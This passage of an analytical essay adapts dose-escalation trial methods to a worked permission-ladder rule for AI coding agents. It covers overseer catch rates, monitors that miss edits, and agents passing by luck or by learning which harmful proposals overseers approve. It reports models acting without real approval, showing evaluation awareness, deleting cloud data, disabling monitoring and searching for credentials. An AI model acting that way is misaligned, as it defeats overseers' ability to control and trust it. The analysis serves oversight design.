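If three patients receive the third dose, the probability that at least two have DLTs is 50% with the first drug and 24% with the other. If the design then returns to the second dose and stays there, that dose is right for the first drug but wrong for the other. Treating more patients at the second dose cannot correct the mistake, because both drugs have the same DLT rate there. A design that is certain to settle on the right dose for the first drug must therefore have some chance of settling on the wrong dose for the other.

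The CRM can avoid this result because its curve links the doses through a single adjustable number, provided the curve meets the condition described earlier. Azriel and colleagues note that the problem returns when the curve has two or more adjustable numbers.

Without such a curve, a trial can still identify the MTD if it keeps using a second dose. Under a rule Mukerjee proposed in 1981, patients enter in pairs. One receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is just below the target, and the other receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is just above it. Azriel and colleagues prove that if the target lies between the true rates of two doses, the trial eventually uses only those two and identifies which is the MTD, but about half the patients receive the other dose.

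They then choose between the two doses at random, so that fewer patients receive a dose other than the MTD. The k-th time that the same two doses lie on either side of the target, the next patient receives the estimated MTD with probability 1 − 1/k and the other dose with probability 1/k. Of the first 1,000 such patients, seven or eight would receive the other dose on average. The estimate still settles on the true MTD because the trial never entirely stops testing the other dose, and the probability that a patient receives the true MTD approaches 1.

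None of this shows that the CRM is a bad choice for an ordinary trial. The table gives results from simulated trials of 50 patients.

| Curve and design | Trials that found the MTD | Patients given the MTD |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steep, CRM | 65% | 51% |
| Fairly steep, Mukerjee's pairs | 63% | 37% |
| Nearly flat, CRM | 27% | 21% |
| Nearly flat, Mukerjee's pairs | 34% | 24% |

On the steeper curve, testing doses in pairs was considerably worse for patients and brought no benefit. On the flatter curve, which the CRM's assumed curve fitted badly, pairs did slightly better on both measures. The advantage of testing two doses became clearer in simulated trials of several hundred patients, a size that first-in-human trials almost never reach.

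### Questions for a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent also has to keep testing its beliefs, but it does so by asking its mentor. If each situation has n coordinates, the number of questions grows as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

where T is the number of steps. The table evaluates this for a million steps, along with the limit on how much more likely the agent is than its mentor to cause a catastrophe. Both columns leave out constants and logarithms.

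| Coordinates n | Questions in a million steps | Limit on extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

The agent needs at least this many questions. Under the theorem's settings, it asks at random on 10% of steps with one coordinate and 72% with ten. It also asks about unfamiliar situations. With ten coordinates, the run would have to last 10⁴² steps before the random questions fell to 10% of the total.

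The limits on risk, however, are too optimistic, because the full formula multiplies them by the logarithm of T (about 14 here) and by other constants. The logarithm alone raises the limit from 1% to 14% with one coordinate and to above 100% with ten, so with ten the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of this length. The 2025 algorithm would ask roughly 32,000 questions with one coordinate and 530,000 with ten, again ignoring constants.

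In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds per decision with the simplest screen. At that speed, 100,000 questions would take 444 hours, or 11 working weeks, and 720,000 would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

The agent needs so many answers partly because it learns nothing from its own actions, whereas a trial yields data from every patient, though some are harmed. The theorem also has to hold for a very wide range of situations and mentors, so an agent in a simpler setting might need much less help than this algorithm requests.

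### Hours spent watching

Saunders and colleagues, who trained a classifier to take over from a human watching Atari games, give a formula for the time that person needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples. The overseer therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

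The time was short because the agent was bad at avoiding catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to attempt them only about once in 100,000 observations. The classifier is simple, since it only has to recognise when a paddle is near the bottom of the screen. But if the researchers had started with the trained agent, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 111 days without a break, or 333 days at eight hours a day.

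This problem gets worse when the danger is hard to reach. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where the character can fall off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to find them all, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

Later robots have learned from far less human time, such as the delivery robot's seven minutes of supervision. But a more efficient agent can increase the human time needed to train this kind of classifier, because it soon stops providing examples of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, perhaps after practising in a simulation. For a coding agent, this could mean provoking dangerous commands in a sandbox instead of waiting for them to occur in real work. The classifier would then learn from the dangers the testers thought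 of, which may differ from those that arise later.

### When the harm is too rare to see

Sometimes an operator has no examples of harm, only a record without any. If the actions are independent, the formula behind Taneja and Weber's approval rule, (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the highest harm rate p that n harmless actions leave plausible at the 95% level. For small p, the answer is approximately

p = 3/n

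The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For a 5% failure rate, the approximation gives 60 clean approvals instead of the exact 59.

| Actions without harm | Highest plausible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Thirty patients without a DLT are good evidence that a dose's DLT rate is below a 25% target, but weak evidence about rarer harms. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* cites an analysis of 465 early cancer trial protocols in which the risk of death from treatment was below 1%. If a dose had a 1% risk of death, 74% of trials that gave it to 30 patients would have no deaths.

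An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could complete 30,000 in a month, but a person who spent 16 seconds reviewing each one would need 133 hours. The agent would also have to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent that does harm once in 100,000 actions still has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once in 30,000. After one harm, the operator needs about 47,000 actions in total, with no further harm, to support the same limit.

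A prior can reduce the number of new actions the operator needs to observe. If the operator already has evidence equivalent to 20,000 harmless actions, another 10,000 would be enough. That evidence would have to come from a relevant source, such as similar work by the same agent, and the operator would have to decide how much of it still applies.

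## A permission rule built from overdose control, worked through

An operator who lets an agent earn permissions has to decide how long a clean record to require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Overdose control offers one way to calculate the required length. The rule below is an illustration, not a published or tested method.

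### The rule

Suppose a coding agent has five permission levels: reading files, editing them, running commands, merging changes into shared code, and deploying software to users. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar series of levels, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. At each new level, the agent asks before every action, and an overseer approves or refuses. Each refused action counts as a harm, even though the overseer stopped it.

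The operator chooses a tolerable harm rate, θ, and a feasibility bound, α. The agent may act without asking at a level once the posterior probability that its harm rate there exceeds θ is at most α. It then starts asking permission at the next level, and it can't skip levels. EWOC uses the same kind of probability to choose the next patient's dose.

With a uniform prior and no refusals in n requests, the probability that the harm rate exceeds θ is

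(1 − θ)^(n+1)

If θ is 0.05, this probability is 95% before the first request, 25.03% after 26 clean requests and 23.8% after 27, so with α at 0.25 the agent needs 27 clean requests. The table gives the number needed at each level, using example tolerances that get stricter as the possible damage grows.

| Level | Tolerable harm rate θ | Clean requests, α = 0.25 | Clean requests, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
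| Read files | 10% | 13 | 28 |
| Edit files | 5% | 27 | 58 |
| Run commands | 2% | 68 | 148 |
| Merge changes | 1% | 137 | 298 |
| Deploy software | 0.1% | 1,385 | 2,994 |

Some operators would never grant an agent the last level of permission. Taneja and Weber's software never lets an agent deploy unattended, whatever its record. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even when its automatic check is running.

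As in EWOC, α reflects how much worse it is to open a level too early than to make a safe agent keep asking. Opening too early counts as three times as bad when α is 0.25 and 19 times as bad when α is 0.05.

The prior matters a great deal at these sample sizes. The uniform prior has an average harm rate of 50%. If the operator instead used a prior with an average of 5% (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19), the agent would need only nine clean requests to start editing files unasked, rather than 27, because the operator's opinion would count as much as 18 clean requests.

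### What a refusal costs

If the overseer refuses one of the n requests, the probability becomes

(1 − θ)^(n+1) + (n+1) × θ × (1 − θ)^n

For editing files, with α at 0.25 and one refusal, the agent needs 52 requests in total, including the refused one. With two refusals it needs 77. The rule is coherent in the sense that a refusal can never open a level, because it always raises the probability that the level is too risky.

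The same formula can also revoke permission for a level. Suppose the agent has made 27 clean requests and started editing files unasked, and its next edit does harm. The probability that its harm rate exceeds 5% rises from 24% to 57%. The agent must go back to asking, and needs 24 more clean requests to regain permission.

Taneja and Weber mention a posterior of this kind as an alternative to their own rule, under which any refusal resets the count to zero. They expect the posterior to require fewer approvals, but they prefer the reset because an auditor can check it by counting. Whether it does require fewer depends on when the refusal comes. With θ and α both at 0.05, the posterior requires 92 requests in total if there is one refusal, whenever it occurs. Their rule requires 59 consecutive approvals after the refusal, so the total is 109 requests if the overseer refuses the 50th but only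 60 if the overseer refuses the first.

A more serious weakness of the reset is that an agent can keep trying until it gets lucky. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would need 392 requests on average to get 59 clean ones in a row. They present this as the burden of the rule, but it also means that such an agent is certain to pass eventually. An agent with a 10% failure rate would also pass eventually, though it would need about 5,000 requests on average.

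### What asking changes

In a trial, researchers can get direct evidence about an untried dose only by giving it to someone. An agent can get evidence about an untried level by asking questions, without risking injury.

Suppose 20% of an agent's edits would do harm. If it made 27 edits without asking, five or six would be harmful on average. If it asks first and the overseer catches every harmful proposal, the operator gets the same information from five or six refusals. At Hossain and colleagues' median of 16 seconds per decision, 27 requests take about seven minutes.

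The rule therefore needs no curve linking the levels, and a misleading record at one level can't make the next one look safe. The agent also can't get stuck, because it can always ask for another chance. But it must build a new record at each level, so opening all five with α at 0.25 takes at least 1,630 requests, 1,385 of them for deployment.

The rule works only if the agent waits for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. The model often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). An operator would need separate software that holds each action until a person approves it.

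The rule also allows much more harm than it may seem to. After 27 clean requests, the posterior mean is 1/29, or 3.4%. If the agent then made 1,000 edits without asking and nobody intervened, the operator should expect about 34 harms. Taneja and Weber make a similar point about a much stricter limit. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 99.3%. They suggest that an operator with a budget for failures should work backwards from it. Under a uniform prior, the agent needs 998 clean requests before the operator can expect no more than one harm in the next 1,000 actions.

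### When the overseer misses harms

So far the overseer has caught everything. If an overseer catches only a share c of harmful requests, a request passes without a refusal with probability 1 − c × p, where p is the agent's true harm rate. The condition for opening a level becomes, apart from a negligible correction,

(1 − c × θ)^(n+1) ≤ α

An overseer who misses a fifth of harms has c = 0.8, which raises the number of clean requests needed for editing files from 27 to 33. The increase stays small until the overseer becomes very unreliable.

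| Share of harms caught | Clean requests needed, θ = 0.05, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27 |
| 89% (Anthropic's automatic check, on planted commands) | 30 |
| 80% | 33 |
| 60% | 45 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's paid testers) | 203 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 or more requests) | 553 |

In the last row, asking permission loses most of its value. An agent with a 5% harm rate makes about 28 harmful proposals in 553 requests, and an overseer who catches one in 20 would approve about 26 of them. The operator would then be getting its evidence from actual injuries, as a trial does. Approval fatigue also sets in over long runs of requests, so overseers have the least attention left at the stricter levels, where they need it most.

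The catch rate can't be worked out from the record alone. An agent with a 5% harm rate and an overseer who catches everything produce the same number of refusals on average as an agent with a 25% harm rate and an overseer who catches a fifth. Weber and Taneja note that few corrections may only mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting test cases from time to time.

The operator needs a fair number of these tests. An overseer who caught 16 of 20 planted requests would have an observed catch rate of 80%, but one whose true rate is only 60% would do at least that well about 5% of the time. A cautious operator would therefore use 60% and require 45 clean requests instead of 33. Planting many dangerous requests may also make the overseer more alert than usual, so the tests could overstate how many the overseer normally catches.

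The uncertainty remains when software replaces the person. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Anthropic's automatic check on 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported. This was particularly because the check did not monitor some file edits. If an action never reaches the overseer, c is zero, and no number of clean requests is enough.

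### Repeated checks and several levels

Trial statisticians would ask how often the rule opens a level that it shouldn't. This is easy to calculate for a single level. The table assumes that the overseer is perfect, that θ = 0.05 and α = 0.25, and that the operator checks the posterior after every request.

| Agent's true harm rate | Chance of passing after 27 requests | Chance of passing within 77 requests |
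|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 97% |
| 3% | 44% | 70% |
| 6% | 19% | 29% |
| 10% | 6% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The rule is good at stopping clearly dangerous agents but poor at stopping those just over the limit. It also makes some safe agents wait. Repeated checking has little effect on the chance of wrongly promoting an agent with a 10% harm rate, but raises that chance from 19% to 29% for an agent with a 6% rate.

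If harm rates across many agents followed the prior, at most a quarter of the agents that passed would be over the limit, however often the operator checked. A Bayesian could therefore argue that frequent checking is not a problem. But this guarantee, like EWOC's, relies on an average over imaginary cases, and an operator usually has one agent.

Having several levels adds to the problem. If each of the five levels had a 25% probability of being too risky when it was opened, an average of 1.25 levels would be too risky. If the levels were also independent, the chance of at least one being too risky would be 76%. Taneja and Weber estimate that an operator with 100 separate records, each tested at the 5% level, should expect about five wrong promotions.

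One possible remedy is to divide the allowance for risk among the levels, as the trial algorithm SAFE-T divides its allowance for unsafe doses among patients. Dividing 0.25 equally among five levels gives α = 0.05 for each, which keeps the probability that any level is too risky to at most 25%, even if the levels aren't independent. The last column of the first table gives the numbers for this rule. The minimum total rises from 1,630 requests to 3,526, or nearly 16 hours of decisions at 16 seconds each.

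Fixing the rule in advance also helps. Wheeler advises investigators to specify any change in the feasibility bound before the trial begins and to simulate its effects. Otherwise they may choose the bound to justify a dose they already want to give. An operator with an impatient team faces the same temptation, because raising α to 0.35 after 20 clean requests would open the level at once.

### Tasks that are not alike

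The formula assumes that every request at a level is independent and carries the same risk. Suppose 90% of the agent's edits are to documentation and never do harm, while 10% are to configuration files and do harm 40% of the time. The overall harm rate is 4%, so the agent should pass, and it has a 33% chance of passing after 27 requests. But if its next job consists entirely of configuration changes, its harm rate will be 40%.

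Separate records for each kind of file would prevent this, if the operator had thought to keep them, because the probability of 27 clean configuration edits in a row would be about one in a million. They work better in a trial, where patients stay in the same group, than for an agent, whose mix of work can change in an afternoon.

For kinds of work that nobody anticipated, the familiarity check that Plaut and colleagues use is more helpful than anything in dose-escalation trials. An operator could add it to the rule, so that an agent with permission to edit files still asks when an edit looks unlike any the overseer has approved. The operator would then need a reliable measure of similarity.

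Similar requests can also provide less information than their number suggests. If 27 requests came from three tasks, each with nine nearly identical edits, they might provide only as much information as three independent requests. The posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds 5% would then be 81% instead of 24%. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their own count as a minimum. Counting one result per task, as a trial counts one result per patient, would correct most of this error.

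### An agent that changes

If an agent gets a new model partway through its record, the earlier results describe the old model, and a long record makes the change harder to notice. Suppose an agent makes 500 edits without harm, its developer updates the model, and five of the next 50 edits do harm. The posterior probability that the agent's harm rate exceeds 5% is less than one in a million when calculated from the whole record, but 96% when calculated from the last 50 edits alone. Using the whole record, the rule would leave the permission in place when the operator should withdraw it.

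Starting again after every update is the safe choice, and for file editing it takes only 27 requests. For deployment it takes at least 1,385, and developers may release updates faster than an agent can regain permission. The operator could instead give old results partial weight, as TITE-CRM does for patients still under observation. If 27 clean requests from the old version counted half, the new version would need 13 more. But one half is a guess, because TITE-CRM derives its weights from an assumption about when harm appears, and nothing in the agent's record shows how much of it still applies after an update.

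Designers of permission ladders mostly rely on automatic demotion. Under *Soei*, an agent loses a level when its results in repeated tests or real use worsen past a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. Weber and Taneja also demote automatically, and they require fresh evidence and a new human authorisation before restoring a level. They treat worsening scores as a reason to roll the agent back only if the agent itself has become worse, and not if the person it works for has changed their method or the standard for judging the work has shifted.

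Learning weakens the analogy further, because the agent can change with every answer. In Weber and Taneja's system, each correction goes into a memory that affects later outputs within hours, without changing the underlying model. Suppose an agent drew five refusals in its first 20 requests, learned from them and made no further mistakes. Under the posterior rule, it would need 147 requests in total, because the formula never stops counting the early refusals. With a reset, it would need only 27 clean requests after the last refusal. Discarding old refusals may therefore be more accurate for an agent that learns, but it also gives an agent that hasn't improved more chances to pass by luck.

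Weber and Taneja require the correction rate to be falling as well as low, which partly addresses this. But an agent could lower its correction rate by learning which harmful proposals the overseer tends to approve. Trials have no safeguard against this, since a drug can't adapt to the committee that reviews it. Trial methods also can't show how an agent would behave unobserved. This is a concern with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the coding tasks that OpenAI simulated.

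### Harm too rare to count

The same simulation gives an idea of how rare serious harm can be. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, using a language model to imitate the computer's responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) for behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 such flags (0.135%).

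If those flags were accurate and each task were one request, the newer model would meet the 0.1% limit for deployment and the older one would not. Yet the newer model would have only a 15% chance of making 2,994 clean requests in a row, and the older one a 2% chance. Because the rule keeps counting after a refusal, it would eventually separate the two. On the full 54,218 tasks, the posterior probability that the newer model exceeds 0.1% is below 1%. But a person would need 241 hours to review that many tasks at 16 seconds each.

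Trials learn more from each patient by also counting side effects too mild to be DLTs. The same approach looks promising for agents. The monitor flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's tasks, mild flags were over 200 times as common as severe ones. Astra had 30% fewer mild flags than Sol and 53% fewer severe ones, and an operator could have seen the difference in mild flags after several hundred tasks. Mild flags would still have been an imperfect guide, because flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra.

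Some harms also take several steps, so a clean record of single attempts can be misleading. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies how many failed attempts an evaluator must observe before concluding that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The number depends partly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the task has three steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that returns to the beginning after any failure has about an 8% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, compared with 99.8% for an agent that keeps the steps it has completed.

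The permission rule can't represent this distinction because it scores each request separately. A dose-escalation trial can't either, since a patient's DLT doesn't depend on how far previous patients got. The operator would have to know the steps in advance and test the agent from each one, which is possible for a danger that somebody has already described. For harms that are both very rare and unforeseen, neither the posterior nor any of the trial methods provides a usable number, so the operator has to keep requiring the agent to ask permission or make the action unavailable to it.
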